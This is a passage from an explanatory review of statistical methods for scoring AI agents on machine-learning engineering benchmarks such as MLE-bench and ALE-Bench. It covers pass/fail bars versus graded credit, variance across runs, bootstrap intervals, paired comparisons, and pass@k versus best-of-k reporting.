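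The difficulty of reaching a minimum based on human results also changes over time. Many of the MLE-bench contests are years old, and agents can use methods and pretrained models that did not exist when people competed. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this may make older contests easier. Other differences favour the humans, who often had weeks or months, while the agent has 24 hours, and who sometimes had more labelled data. No single correction accounts for all these differences, so "above the median" means above the median of the people who entered that contest, with the tools available that year.

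How hard it is to beat the median human also depends on which contests the evaluator picks. Weco AI reported that AIDE beat more than half of human competitors on a set of Kaggle contests. Chan and colleagues found that models available when Weco AI announced this would beat the median only about 10% of the time on the contests in MLE-bench, and they attribute the gap to harder contests. The two results use different measures (an average rank and a share of contests above the median), but a difference this large is a reason not to treat the median human as a fixed standard.

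### A bar or graded credit

Every minimum described so far turns a score into a pass or fail. Graded credit instead gives a better submission more points at any level of performance. Qiang and colleagues adopted HumanRank, a graded score, because they considered medals too coarse to reward gradual improvement. They wanted the scores partly for training agents, and a score that stays at zero while an agent improves from the bottom tenth to the median provides no training signal.

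For evaluation, the disagreement is about whether the grade separates agents better than the bar does. Dong and colleagues tested this in November 2026 by rescoring existing runs from several benchmarks. They sorted the top ten agents on each benchmark into tiers of statistically indistinguishable agents. Going down the ranking, they started a new tier whenever an agent was significantly worse than the leader of the current one. They set the test so that the chance of any false split was 5%.

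The clearest case for graded credit is ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests on optimisation problems, with results for 145 models. The top ten models form three tiers when scored by contest performance, but only one when scored by whether they beat the median human. Five models beat the median on 39 of the 40 problems, so that threshold leaves almost no room to distinguish between them. When the tasks were randomly resampled, the threshold gave a single tier every time, while graded credit gave at least two in 99.6% of resamples. The exact count of three is less certain because there are only 40 tasks.

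The table shows the number of tiers under three ways of scoring the same runs. "Capped credit" rewards partial progress towards the reference but nothing beyond it, while "open credit" also rewards progress beyond it.

| Benchmark | Runs that beat the reference | Pass/fail bar | Capped credit | Open credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench | 47.8% | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| AlgoTune | 70.6% | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| SWE-fficiency | 36.3% | 4 | 5 | 4 |
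| MLE-bench | 10.8% | 4 | 3 | 3 |

AlgoTune and SWE-fficiency both measure how much faster agents can make code run, though SWE-fficiency covers only seven models. On ALE-Bench, the gain comes entirely from giving credit for results above the reference, because capping credit at the reference still leaves all the models in one tier.

On MLE-bench, by contrast, a medal threshold distinguishes the best agents better than graded credit does. It separates the top ten of 27 agents into four tiers, while graded credit separates them into three. A second measure, which approaches 1 when the five best agents are indistinguishable, is 0.10 for medals and 0.73 for graded credit. Dong and colleagues attribute the difference to the heavy tail of Kaggle metrics, where a few extreme scores add so much noise that the average becomes less precise. A medal limits each run to at most one point, so extreme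 scores have less effect on the average.

The case against pass/fail scoring depends on how well the agents perform, because a bar separates agents only while their results fall on both sides of it. Only 10.8% of the MLE-bench runs in this comparison reached the gold-medal score that served as the reference for graded credit. But the newest agents, such as Pro² Agent, win medals on most tasks. If medal rates keep rising, the medal bar will probably stop separating the leaders, as the median bar did on ALE-Bench, and a floor at the median would stop separating them sooner.

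Raising the minimum can separate the leading models, but it can also hide differences among the rest and progress over time. When Dong and colleagues raised the ALE-Bench minimum from the median human to the contest winner, the top ten models released after 2025 split into two tiers. However, 89% of the earlier models and 73% of the later ones scored zero on every task.

FrontierCS 2 shows both sides of this trade-off within single tasks. In one, the agent must shorten the messages of a system for private database lookups. Muse Wonder 1.0 found a way to cut far more bytes than any other passing run, but its pass counts the same as theirs. Its graded score didn't properly reflect the discovery either, since GPT-6.1 Sol scored slightly higher with a much smaller saving. Graded credit helps only if the scale measures what matters. Mang and colleagues keep the pass rate as their main metric,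 but they also fit an index of ability that uses each metric's outcome and the margin over the reference, so that a near miss counts for more than an attempt that falls far short.

Dong and colleagues propose combining a bar with a grade. For a quantity J, such as a running time, their score is

s = G × min(3, max(0, log(J/J0) / log(J1/J0)))

The gate G is 1 if the submission passes a deterministic acceptance check and 0 otherwise. J0 is the baseline and J1 the reference, both fixed with a date so that later versions of a benchmark can use the same scale. Suppose the original program takes 80 seconds and an expert's version takes 20, which is two halvings. An agent that cuts the time to 40 seconds has achieved one of them and scores 0.5. At 20 seconds it scores 1, and at 10 seconds, after three halvings, it scores 1.5. At 160 seconds the fraction is negative, so the score is 0. If the program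 gives wrong answers, G is 0 and so is the score, however fast the program runs.

The logarithm gives equal ratios equal weight, so halving the time adds the same amount to the score whatever the starting time. It also reduces the influence of outliers. Contest scores on one ALE-Bench problem span four orders of magnitude, and the top 5% of tasks supply 79% of the total under linear scoring but 11% under logarithmic scoring.

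The cap of 3 prevents any task from adding more than three times what matching the reference would. In the running-time example, the agent reaches the cap at 1.25 seconds, and further speedups don't raise its score. The cap mainly limits the effect of tasks where the reference barely beats the baseline. On one SWE-fficiency task, the expert's speedup was only 1.001, so log(J1/J0) is almost zero and any real improvement would produce a very large score. Without the cap, that one task would make up a third of the total. Dong and colleagues describe the value 3 as a convention. The cap affected 4% of the ALE-Bench runs, and changing it to 2 or removing it hardly altered how well the scores agreed with human contest ratings.

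Many Kaggle metrics have no natural zero, so ratios make little sense for them. The proposal scores these metrics with the linear formula (J − J0) / (J1 − J0) instead of the logarithmic fraction, and keeps the same gate, floor and cap. This linear version did no better than medals on MLE-bench. The evidence therefore supports graded credit most clearly for optimisation and speed, and gives no reason yet to abandon medals for ranking agents on Kaggle tasks.

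### Why the floor needs its own column

A performance floor distorts results most when evaluators count runs below it as invalid and average only the valid ones, because this removes the worst results and raises the average. An agent with one run at 0.9 and nine below the floor would average 0.9.

*MLRC-BENCH* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) shows how much this can matter. Its seven tasks come from research competitions at machine-learning conferences. It uses the linear normalised score multiplied by 100, with the organisers' baseline at 0 and the top human at 100, and scores below the baseline stay negative. The first column of figures in the table is the published average over the seven tasks, using the best of eight trials for each task. The other two columns are recalculated from the task scores, the second with negative scores set to zero and the third with tasks that have negative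 scores left out. All five agents use the MLAB scaffold.

| Model | Published average | Negative scores set to 0 | Tasks below baseline left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-exp-1206 | 9.3 | 9.5 | 13.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6.3 | 7.1 | 9.9 |
| GPT-4o | 5.4 | 8.7 | 12.2 |
| o3-mini | 4.2 | 5.0 | 7.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −5.2 | 9.0 | 12.7 |

Setting a single result to zero moves Claude 3.5 Sonnet from last place to second. It scored −94.7 on a task about making a model forget some of its training data, nearly as far below the baseline as the top human was above it. Setting that score to zero keeps it from outweighing six other tasks. Most people who only want to know how often an agent improves on the baseline would accept that, but someone who planned to use the agent's output unchecked would want to know about the low score.

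Leaving failed tasks out of the average is harder to defend. Every agent in the table fell below the baseline on two of the seven tasks, so each average in the last column is 1.4 times the one beside it, even though no agent performed any better. If the agents had failed on different numbers of tasks, the agent with the most failures would have gained the most from leaving them out.

In IDA-Bench, measuring success only among valid submissions also favours models with more invalid ones. Li and colleagues report three figures for each model: the share of runs with a valid submission, the share that reached the human notebook's score, and the second as a percentage of the first. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each reached the human score on 10 of the 25 tasks, but their success rates among valid submissions are 45%, 42% and 40%, because Gemini had three invalid submissions, o4-mini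 had one and Claude had none. OpenAI's o3 succeeded once in three valid submissions, so its rate of 33% puts it ahead of DeepSeek-V3, which succeeded six times in 24 (25%). The table includes all three figures, so readers can see where the ratio comes from.

Dong and colleagues similarly recommend reporting first the share of runs that pass the gate, then the mean score, with a run that fails the gate counted as zero. Their formula also gives zero to a run that passes the gate but does no better than the baseline. A reader can't tell from the gate rate and the mean alone whether an agent produced many results below the floor or many modest ones just above it. Also reporting the share of all runs that cleared the floor distinguishes the two cases.

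## Why one run is not enough, and how many are

Grading in MLE-bench is deterministic, so the same file always gets the same score. However, Chan and colleagues warn on the benchmark's public page that agents can vary a lot from run to run, and they ask anyone reporting a result to repeat the evaluation at least three times.

In benchmarks, a seed usually means one repetition of the whole task set. The word comes from random-number generators, where the seed is the starting number and the same seed always produces the same sequence. Evaluators can't replay an agent's run that way, because much of the variation comes from things they don't control.

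### Where the variation comes from

Two runs of the same agent on the same task can differ because a language model picks each word or word fragment at random from those it rates as likely. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness, and at 0 the model always picks the most likely option. In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, a Meta study, Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) set it to 0.6 for one of their models. A small difference in an early plan can lead the agent to a different method, which shapes the rest of the run. In *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?*, another Meta study, Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2025) found that agents using the stronger language models proposed an average of 3.5 different kinds of model in their first five ideas for a task, so two runs can easily end up developing different kinds.

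Training adds more randomness. A neural network usually starts from random values and is trained on examples in random order, so the same code can produce slightly different predictions each time. Small differences matter because medal thresholds are close together. Audran-Reiss and colleagues found that the gap between the bronze threshold and the best human score is often below 3%.

Time limits can also make results differ between runs. Toledo and colleagues stopped any script that ran for more than four hours, so a script that needs just under four hours could finish in one run and fail in the next if the machine was a little slower. They also found that outside model providers slowed down as more agents ran at once. Extra time doesn't always help. When Chan and colleagues graded a GPT-4o agent's best attempt every hour, its medal count sometimes fell because the AIDE scaffold had replaced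 a better solution with a worse one.

Every agent that tries many solutions and submits one has to choose using its own validation data, and a lucky validation score can lead it to pick the wrong candidate. Toledo and colleagues estimate that choosing the candidate with the best test score would have raised medal rates by 9 to 13 percentage points, without any change to how the agents searched.

### The variance of a benchmark average

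An agent's true medal rate on a task is the share of runs that would win a medal if it could attempt the task endlessly. A reported average differs from the agent's true average for two reasons. The true rate varies between tasks, so a different selection of tasks would give a different average, and a few runs give only a rough estimate of the true rate on each task.

Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, puts both on the same scale. For T tasks with K independent runs each,

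variance of the average = B / T + W / (T × K)

B is the between-task variance, which measures how much the true rate differs from task to task. W is the within-task variance, which measures how much single runs of the same task differ, averaged over the tasks. The square root of the whole expression is the standard error, which is roughly how far the reported average is likely to be from the average over all tasks of the same kind.

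The variances are easy to calculate for medals, because each run scores either 1 or 0. If the agent's true medal rate on a task is p, the variance of its runs on that task is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when the agent wins a medal half the time and 0 when it always or never does. If the overall medal rate is m, then B and W add up to m(1 − m).

An entry on the MLE-bench leaderboard gives a rough estimate of W, the variance between runs of the same task, and B, the variance between tasks. AIRA-dojo, agent software built by Toledo and colleagues, has a medal rate of 31.60 ± 0.82% with OpenAI's o3. The percentages in that row match 474 medals in 1,500 runs, or 20 complete passes through the 75 tasks. Multiplying the square of 0.0082 by 1,500 gives W ≈ 0.101. The total variance is 0.316 × 0.684 ≈ 0.216, which leaves B ≈ 0.115. Nearly half the variance therefore comes from differences between runs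 of the same task. This fits the finding by Toledo and colleagues that some agents' medals vary as much within tasks as between them.

The table applies these two values to five ways of using computing time. All errors are standard errors in percentage points. The last column is for a single task on which the agent wins a medal half the time.

| Design | Total runs | Error for other tasks of the same kind | Error for these tasks only | Error for a single task |
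|---|---|---|---|---|
| 225 tasks, 1 run each | 225 | 3.1 | 2.1 | 50 |
| 75 tasks, 3 runs each | 225 | 4.5 | 2.1 | 29 |
| 22 tasks, 10 runs each | 220 | 7.5 | 2.1 | 16 |
| 75 tasks, 1 run each | 75 | 5.4 | 3.7 | 50 |
| 75 tasks, 20 runs each | 1,500 | 4.0 | 0.8 | 11 |

### More tasks or more runs

According to the formula, new tasks are more useful than repeated runs for estimating how an agent performs on machine-learning engineering in general. Adding tasks shrinks both B / T and W / (T × K), while repeating the same tasks shrinks only W / (T × K). Even with unlimited repeats, the 75-task benchmark in the table would have an error of 3.9 points when used to estimate performance on other tasks. Going from three runs per task to 20 lowers the error by only half a point and takes another 30,600 hours of GPU time.

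In FrontierCS 2, the benchmark of 48 computer science tasks, Mang and colleagues gave each of 12 agents one run per task. Repeating the runs would have taken a lot of compute because the judge has to measure every submission on real workloads. For the video-generation task alone, each run can use up to 15 GPU hours for the agent's experiments and 364 for scoring, so a second run by all 12 agents could use more than 4,500 GPU hours.

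With one run per task, an evaluator can still estimate the total error, because the spread of results across tasks includes the random variation in each run. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 28 of the 48 tasks, which gives a standard error of about 7 percentage points and a 95% interval of roughly 44% to 72% for its pass rate. Mang and colleagues calculate intervals for their index of ability by resampling the tasks, and conclude that the intervals distinguish only agents whose scores are far apart.

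A single run can't show whether an agent failed a particular task because it lacks the ability or because it had a bad run. To allow for this, Mang and colleagues include a "run effect" in the statistical model behind their index, which represents how far each run landed above or below the agent's general strength. The effect is large. If an agent normally has an even chance of beating the human reference on some metric, that chance rises to 89% in a run one standard deviation above its usual level and falls to 11% in a run equally far below. But each agent attempted each task only once, so the run effect also includes any special aptitude an agent has for a task, which only repeated runs could separate from luck.

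New tasks also help less when they resemble existing ones. Several FrontierCS 2 tasks come from the same software library, and an agent that misunderstands the library could fail them all. In that case, 48 tasks give less information than the formula assumes.

The argument for repeating tasks is strongest when the claim is about a fixed set of tasks. A leaderboard ranks agents on the same 75 contests, and finding the best agent on those contests doesn't require allowing for other tasks. B / T then drops out, leaving only W / (T × K). Repeats are also the only way to learn how reliably an agent solves a particular task, and are needed to estimate pass@k, the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds.

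Adding tasks isn't always an option, because a team that wants to compare its agent with earlier results has to use the same ones.

Repeating the full benchmark takes a lot of compute, though. Three passes through 75 tasks, at 24 hours per run, take 5,400 GPU hours per agent. Running the language model adds to this. In a single pass, o1-preview with AIDE used an average of 127.5 million input tokens (words or word fragments) and 15 million output tokens. The diversity study by Audran-Reiss and colleagues used 10 to 20 seeds with six language models, for a total of 11,000 runs and 264,000 GPU hours, which is enough to run about 49 agents through the full benchmark three times each.

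Toledo and colleagues argue that running 22 tasks ten times each gives more reliable conclusions than running 75 tasks three times each. The table supports them on single tasks, where the error falls from 29 points with three runs to 16 with ten. They aim to identify an agent's strengths and weaknesses, and three runs per task are too few for that. However, the two designs estimate the average score over their chosen tasks about equally precisely, because they use almost the same number of runs (220 and 225). The 22-task design is clearly worse for estimating performance on other tasks of the same kind. Its 22 tasks are also the Lite set, so extra runs on them would reveal nothing about harder contests.

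### What a leaderboard's margin of error means

Chan and colleagues ask for the mean across seeds, plus or minus one standard error of the mean (SEM). The SEM is the standard deviation of the passes' average scores divided by the square root of the number of passes.

Disarray, the record holder, scores 77.78 ± 0.44 on the full benchmark. This is consistent with three runs that won 58, 58 and 59 medals. Each medal is worth 1.33 points, so the runs would score 77.33%, 77.33% and 78.67%. Their standard deviation is 0.77, and dividing by √3 gives a standard error of 0.44. Repeated runs do not correct for Disarray's known leakage.

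Disarray's "± 0.44" is one SEM. With three passes, a range of one SEM on either side of the mean covers the true value only about 58% of the time. A 95% interval needs a larger multiplier than the usual 1.96, because so few passes give a poor estimate of the spread. Student's t-distribution gives a multiplier of 4.30 for three passes, 2.26 for ten and 2.09 for 20. Disarray's 95% interval is therefore about ± 1.9 points, or 75.9% to 79.7%.

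Even that interval covers only repeat runs on the same 75 tasks. For other tasks of the same kind, the standard error could be as high as √(0.778 × 0.222 / 75), or 4.8 points, which would give a 95% interval of about 68% to 87%. The standard error would be that high if Disarray always won on some tasks and never on the others, because B would then account for all the variance.

On the 22 easiest tasks, Disarray scored 90.91 ± 0.00. It won 20 medals in each pass, though not necessarily on the same tasks. Multiplying that error by 4.30 still gives zero, but an error of zero doesn't mean the result is exact. An agent could always win a medal on 19 of the tasks, never win one on another, and have a 50% chance on each of the remaining two. It would win the same number of medals in all three passes about 16% of the time, and the leaderboard would then show an error of 0.00.

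The more recent results are no more precise. ScienceFlow scored 70.2% over three passes, with a 95% interval of ± 5.1 points. Pro² Agent scored 70.7% in a single pass, which is well inside that interval, so these figures don't show which agent is better.

The error also depends on the evaluator's formula. Chan and colleagues' paper reports a medal rate of 16.9 ± 1.1% for o1-preview with AIDE, from 16 seeds. The leaderboard lists 17.12 ± 0.61% for the same agent. They give no reason for the change, but the leaderboard figure can't be the average of 16 complete passes. Those would total 1,200 runs, in which 205 medals would be 17.08% and 206 would be 17.17%.

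The smaller error may reflect a different calculation rather than steadier results. The paper's error of 1.1 comes from treating all 1,200 runs as independent trials, as if each were on a different task: √(0.169 × 0.831 / 1,200) = 0.011. The leaderboard's errors seem to come from the spread between passes. Its entry for OpenHands with GPT-4o, 4.89 ± 0.44, matches passes with 4, 4 and 3 medals. Treating those 225 runs as independent trials would give an error of 1.4, about three times as large.

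Treating every run as an independent trial makes the standard error too large for a claim about the same 75 tasks, because it counts differences between tasks as random variation between runs. For a claim about other tasks, it makes the standard error too small, because we learn less about other tasks from 16 runs of one task than from one run on each of 16 tasks. For o1-preview, the standard error for other tasks could be as high as 4.3 points.

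### The stratified bootstrap

Toledo and colleagues recommend replacing the SEM with a stratified bootstrap, which estimates the error by resampling the runs. "Stratified" means that the resampling takes place separately within each task:

1. For each task, draw K runs at random from the K that the agent made. The same run can be drawn more than once, so others may be left out.
2. Average the drawn runs over all tasks.
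3. Repeat this thousands of times. The range that contains the middle 95% of the averages is the 95% interval.

Suppose an agent won medals in two of its three runs on a task. A resample of that task will contain three medals 30% of the time, two medals 44%, one medal 22% and none 4%. If the agent won medals in all three runs, every resample will contain three medals, and the task will add nothing to the width of the interval.

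The bootstrap's main advantage over the SEM is that it uses the disagreement between runs on each of the 75 tasks, while the SEM from three passes uses only three averages. This gives a much steadier estimate of W, so the interval doesn't need a multiplier as large as 4.30. However, the bootstrap assumes that runs in the same pass are independent. If a problem at the model provider lowered scores across a whole pass, the spread between pass averages would reflect it, but a bootstrap within tasks would miss most of it.

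The bootstrap's intervals are also too narrow when each task has few runs, because resampling so few underestimates the spread between them. The interval is about 18% too narrow on average with three runs and 5% too narrow with ten. With one run there is nothing to resample, so the interval has no width.

The stratified bootstrap keeps the task set fixed, so its intervals leave out the variation that comes from the choice of tasks. An evaluator who wants to generalise to other tasks has to resample the tasks as well, as Mang and colleagues did. Two papers can therefore both report "bootstrap intervals" when only one of them accounts for the choice of tasks.

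### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

The errors so far apply to one agent's average. When two agents attempt the same tasks, an evaluator can compare them more precisely by taking the difference between their scores on each task (a paired comparison). Hard tasks tend to lower both agents' scores, so much of the between-task variance cancels out.

Suppose agents A and B each attempt 75 tasks once. Both win medals on 34 tasks, only A wins on 12, only B wins on 2, and neither wins on 27. A has 46 medals and B has 36, so A's medal rate is 13.3 percentage points higher.

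If the two averages are treated as unrelated, the standard error of their difference is 8.1 points and the 95% interval runs from −2.5 to 29.1, so A's lead could be chance. The paired calculation uses the 75 differences, 61 of which are zero. It reduces the standard error to 4.8 points and narrows the interval to about 4 to 23, so the same runs are enough to conclude that A is ahead.

Pairing needs no extra runs if the results for each task are public. Every entry on the MLE-bench leaderboard includes its grading reports, so anyone can make such a comparison. Pairing doesn't remove the luck of single runs, though. Some of the 12 tasks that only A won might go to B in a second pass.

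### How many runs a comparison needs

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error, faced this problem earlier. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters* (2018), Henderson and colleagues trained the same algorithm ten times with the same settings and split the runs into two groups of five. The two groups' average results differed so much that they could have come from different algorithms. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal and colleagues re-examined results on a set of Atari games. They found that conclusions based on average scores alone often differed from those of an analysis that accounted for the small number of runs. Audran-Reiss and colleagues used the software library from that paper to calculate their intervals.

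Toledo and colleagues also found that agents on MLE-bench could rank in quite different orders when evaluators used only a few seeds. They ran agents based on DeepSeek-R1 20 times on each of the 22 Lite tasks, used those runs to estimate the range of results each agent could produce, and then simulated the rankings evaluators might see with fewer seeds. They conclude that three seeds may be too few and recommend at least ten per task, preferably 20.

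The smaller the gap between two agents, the greater the risk of ranking them in the wrong order. In their study, a greedy search with Meta's new prompts and memory won medals in 45.5% of runs, and the same search with AIDE's won in 39.8%. Suppose that the true gap is 5.7 points and that W is 0.095, the value implied by AIRA-dojo's leaderboard result on the Lite tasks. By a rough calculation, the order would then be wrong about 27% of the time with one seed, 14% with three and 3% with ten. For a gap of two points, it would be wrong about 35% of the time with three seeds and 17% with 20.

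So no single number of runs is enough for every comparison. If Δ is the true gap between two equally variable agents, an evaluator who wants an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level needs about

K = 15.7 × W / (T × Δ²)

runs per task for each agent. Halving the gap therefore quadruples the number of runs. The table uses W = 0.101 for the full benchmark and 0.095 for Lite, and applies only to claims about those tasks.

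| True gap | Runs per task, all 75 tasks | GPU hours per agent, all 75 tasks | Runs per task, 22 Lite tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 3 | 5,400 | 7 |
| 5 points | 9 | 16,200 | 28 |
| 2 points | 53 | 95,400 | 170 |

By this estimate, the minimum of three seeds that Chan and colleagues ask for is enough to detect a gap of about ten points on the full benchmark. Gaps of roughly that size were common in 2024, but the best recent agents are often within a point or two of each other. Few teams could afford enough runs to rank agents that close, so it would be more honest to report them as tied.

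In the diversity study, Audran-Reiss and colleagues used ten seeds per task to test whether agents do better when they consider a wider range of ideas. They took two agents whose instructions normally encourage varied ideas, and told a second version of each to propose similar ones. Each version ran on all 22 Lite tasks, for a total of 880 runs. The medal rate fell by 6.9 points for one agent and 8.4 for the other. With W at 0.095, the standard error of each difference would be about 2.9 points, so chance would not easily explain either drop. With three seeds, the standard error would have been 5.4 points, and neither drop would have stood out clearly.

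However, about half of the decline in medals came from two tasks, the English and Russian versions of a contest on converting written text to its spoken form. The less varied agents repeatedly tried to use the same language model, T5, and ran out of time. Agents with more varied ideas sometimes made the same mistake but had other solutions to fall back on. This is a plausible reason why variety helps, but because so much of the measured effect comes from two closely related tasks, even 100 seeds would not show whether it is as large on other contests. The stratified bootstrap behind the study's intervals doesn't account for that uncertainty.

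Repeated runs also don't measure the effect of anything that stays the same in every run. When Toledo and colleagues ran AIDE with o1-preview in their own environment, it won medals on 45.9% of the Lite tasks, compared with the 35.2% they cite from the original MLE-bench results. The scaffold design and language model were the same, but the supporting software was different and the graphics card was much more powerful, an Nvidia H200 instead of an A10. The difference of almost 11 points is more than five times the 1.86-point SEM that the leaderboard lists for the original agent on those tasks.

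## Average attempt, best attempt or every attempt

Evaluators who run each task k times can report the average result, the best result, or the share of tasks on which all k runs succeeded, depending on who will use the figure.

The average score estimates what people get if they run the agent once and use whatever it produces. MLE-bench's medal rate is one such average. An average's expected value doesn't depend on the number of runs, so a result from three runs can be compared with one from twenty. The best score, however, tends to rise with more runs. MLRC-BENCH takes the best of eight trials per task and ResearchGym the best of three, so their scores would not be comparable even if the tasks were identical.

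The best of k runs is the right figure for a user who has the budget for k runs and can tell which one is best. A retailer could start eight runs on a sales forecast, keep all eight models, and see which predicts next month's sales most accurately. If a reliable check exists, a user may need only one success in a hundred runs.

Success on all k runs matters to someone who can't check the result. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) proposed this measure for customer-service agents, which must treat the same request the same way every time. GPT-4o completed about 61% of the benchmark's retail tasks in a single run, but only about 25% in all of eight runs. In machine-learning engineering, the nearest equivalent is an agent that rebuilds a model every week with nobody checking the result.

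### Estimating both from the same runs

An evaluator who wants to know what happens with two attempts doesn't have to start a new experiment with pairs of runs. If an agent made n runs on a task and c of them succeeded, the estimates for k attempts are

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

all-k success = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The evaluator calculates these for each task and then averages over the tasks. Papers often write all-k success as pass^k, which is easy to confuse with pass@k.

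Suppose an agent made five runs and two succeeded. The five runs form C(5, 2) = 10 pairs. Three pairs contain only failures, one contains both successes, and the other six contain one of each. So pass@2 is 1 − 3/10 = 0.70, and all-2 success is 1/10 = 0.10. The mean success rate is 2/5 = 0.40.

Counting the pairs avoids the bias that comes from putting the observed rate of 0.40 into the formulas for independent attempts, which gives 1 − 0.6² = 0.64 and 0.4² = 0.16. The bias arises because the observed rate is uncertain and the formulas square it. If the agent's true rate were 0.40, applying the formulas to the observed rate from five runs would give an average of 0.59 for pass@2, when the true value is 0.64.

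Neither estimate works for k larger than n, and both can be unreliable when k is close to n. At k = n there is only one subset of runs, so each task contributes either 0 or 1. Chan and colleagues plotted pass@k only up to half the number of runs. The runs must also be interchangeable. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that this requires earlier attempts to leave nothing behind that could affect later ones. An agent that saves lessons from one attempt for the next breaks this condition.

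*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that when every run on a task fails, the estimated pass@k and its estimated standard error are both zero, even though the agent may still be able to do the task. An agent that succeeds 45% of the time will fail five times in a row in about one case in 20.

### What the extra attempts reveal

Two agents with the same mean can differ greatly on the other two measures. Suppose agent A has a 40% chance of success on every task, while agent B always succeeds on 40% of the tasks and never on the rest. With two attempts per task, A succeeds at least once on 64% of the tasks and both times on 16%, while B scores 40% on both measures. For a given mean, pass@k is therefore higher for the less consistent agent, so publishing pass@k alone makes inconsistency look like an advantage.

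In 2024, Chan and colleagues found that the medal rate of o1-preview with AIDE rose from 16.9% with one attempt to 34.1% with eight. If the agent's chance of a medal had been 16.9% in every contest, it would have won a medal in 77% of them with eight attempts. Its medals were therefore concentrated in a minority of the contests, and with further attempts it mostly won again where it had already won. GPT-4o with AIDE needed six attempts to reach 17.0%, about the same as o1-preview with one.

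*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports all three figures for agents that fix software bugs. Each agent ran ten times on 500 bug reports. DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for this work, fixed 34.4% of the bugs in an average run. In five attempts, it fixed 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time. Mistral's Devstral-2, run with a different scaffold, scored 63.5%, 76.2% and 49.1% on the same measures. Its range is narrower, so its average is a better guide to what a user will get on a particular bug.

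Success on all k attempts (all-k success) can be too harsh a measure for machine-learning engineering. If a run leaves no file, or a file in the wrong format, the user can see that and start again. Poor predictions in a well-formed file are harder to notice. All-k success counts both as failures, so it understates how well the agent would serve someone who repeats the runs that visibly failed.

### Who picks the best run

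Best-of-k suits Kaggle tasks less well than the software example, where a programmer with good tests can recognise a working fix. A user with eight files of predictions can't check them against the hidden labels. Chan and colleagues counted a contest as won if any of the eight attempts earned a medal, but identifying that attempt requires the labels. The 34.1% is therefore an upper limit for someone who must choose one file.

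The February 2026 version of *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) has eight tasks drawn from machine-learning research. Each agent had three rounds per task, with up to 100 steps in each. A round's result was the best test score at any step, and the published result was the best of the three rounds, again by test score. Users could not make either selection because they would not have the test scores.

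This rule also favours agents that produce more candidates. The AI Scientist, the predecessor of AI Scientist v2, completed all its steps, so its result on each task was the best of about 300 attempts. Claude Code often stopped early and completed only 7% of its steps on average, or about 21 per task. The AI Scientist with Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best result on four of the eight tasks, and Zou and colleagues took this as evidence for exploring broadly. Some of its lead may come from having more test scores to choose from.

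The protocol changed in the May 2026 version. The agent now sees only validation scores during its 100 steps. At the end, the benchmark's software selects the version of the code with the best validation score and tests it once. The published figure is the mean of three rounds. On one of the 18 tasks, which requires a model to learn new things without forgetting old ones, AI Scientist v2 has a mean improvement of 0.349 with a spread of ± 0.339. At least one of its rounds must have scored 0.54 or more, and under the old rule only the best round would have been reported.

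In February, Zou and colleagues found that more varied solutions were associated with better results on five of the eight tasks, but in May, Zou and colleagues found no significant link between final performance and the number of distinct kinds of solution an agent tried. Picking the highest test score favours variety, because a wider spread of candidates has a higher maximum. But the tasks, agents and measures also changed, so the new selection rule may not explain the different findings.

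### How much a fair choice gains

A user could choose among attempts by validation score, and the evidence suggests that this captures about half of the gain over a random attempt that perfect hindsight would give. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, a random attempt out of eight scored 25.8 points on average. The attempt with the best score on the development cases, which the agent can see, scored 32.2, and the best attempt in hindsight scored 38.0. Choosing by development score therefore gained 6.4 points (95% interval 5.1 to 7.6) out of a possible 12.2. In a later test on two tasks, with 24 new sets of eight runs and a selection rule fixed in advance, selection recovered 55% of the possible gain.

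Some of the shortfall comes from attempts that pass every development check but score zero on the hidden cases in the final test. This happened in 134 of the 896 attempts at *OWE-Bench*'s software tasks.

The same problem arises within a single run. The loss of 9 to 13 points of medal rate that Toledo and colleagues measured came from the final choice of candidate alone. Misleading validation scores could also have misdirected the search, so the researchers let some agents use test scores throughout. For two of the search methods, this helped no more than correcting the final choice alone. For the two greedy agents, which always build on the current best candidate, the final choice accounted for more than 60% of the gap. So the agents had often produced a better solution than the one they submitted.

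A better validation procedure narrows the gap. Hambardzumyan and colleagues split the labelled data once, using 80% for training, 10% to guide the search and 10% to choose the final solution. With this split, choosing by test score instead would have gained only about 4 percentile points after 24 hours. Choosing on the data that had guided the search worked almost as well as choosing on the untouched 10%. They conclude that the earlier losses came more from noisy scoring than from memorisation of the validation data.

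Holding back labels leaves the agent with less data to train on. *Winning by Peeking* (2026), a study of automated machine learning, separates the effect of this loss from the benefit of seeing the test scores. It trains all candidates on the same 64% of the data, compares selecting by test score with selecting by validation score, and then retrains the candidate chosen by validation score on the full 80% available for training. A benchmark could likewise report an agent's scores under test selection, validation selection, and validation selection with retraining.

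*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) tried two remedies for the selection problem on MLE-bench, a fixed hidden validation split and an early baseline with strict validation rules, but the experiment had too little statistical power for firm conclusions. The gap was a particular problem for search strategies that share little information between attempts. This is a concern for best-of-k, whose runs share none.

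More attempts can make the result worse even when the choice among them is fair. *The Little Scientist* (2026) drew solutions from two large pools and always submitted the one with the best proxy score, a substitute for the true measure. In one pool, the chosen solution's true score fell as the number of draws grew, because a larger sample was more likely to include a faulty solution with an excellent proxy score. The other pool had no such solution, and more draws improved the true score until the gains levelled off. An evaluator who measures only pass@k would miss this danger, because pass@k cannot fall as k increases.

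### Best of k at equal total time

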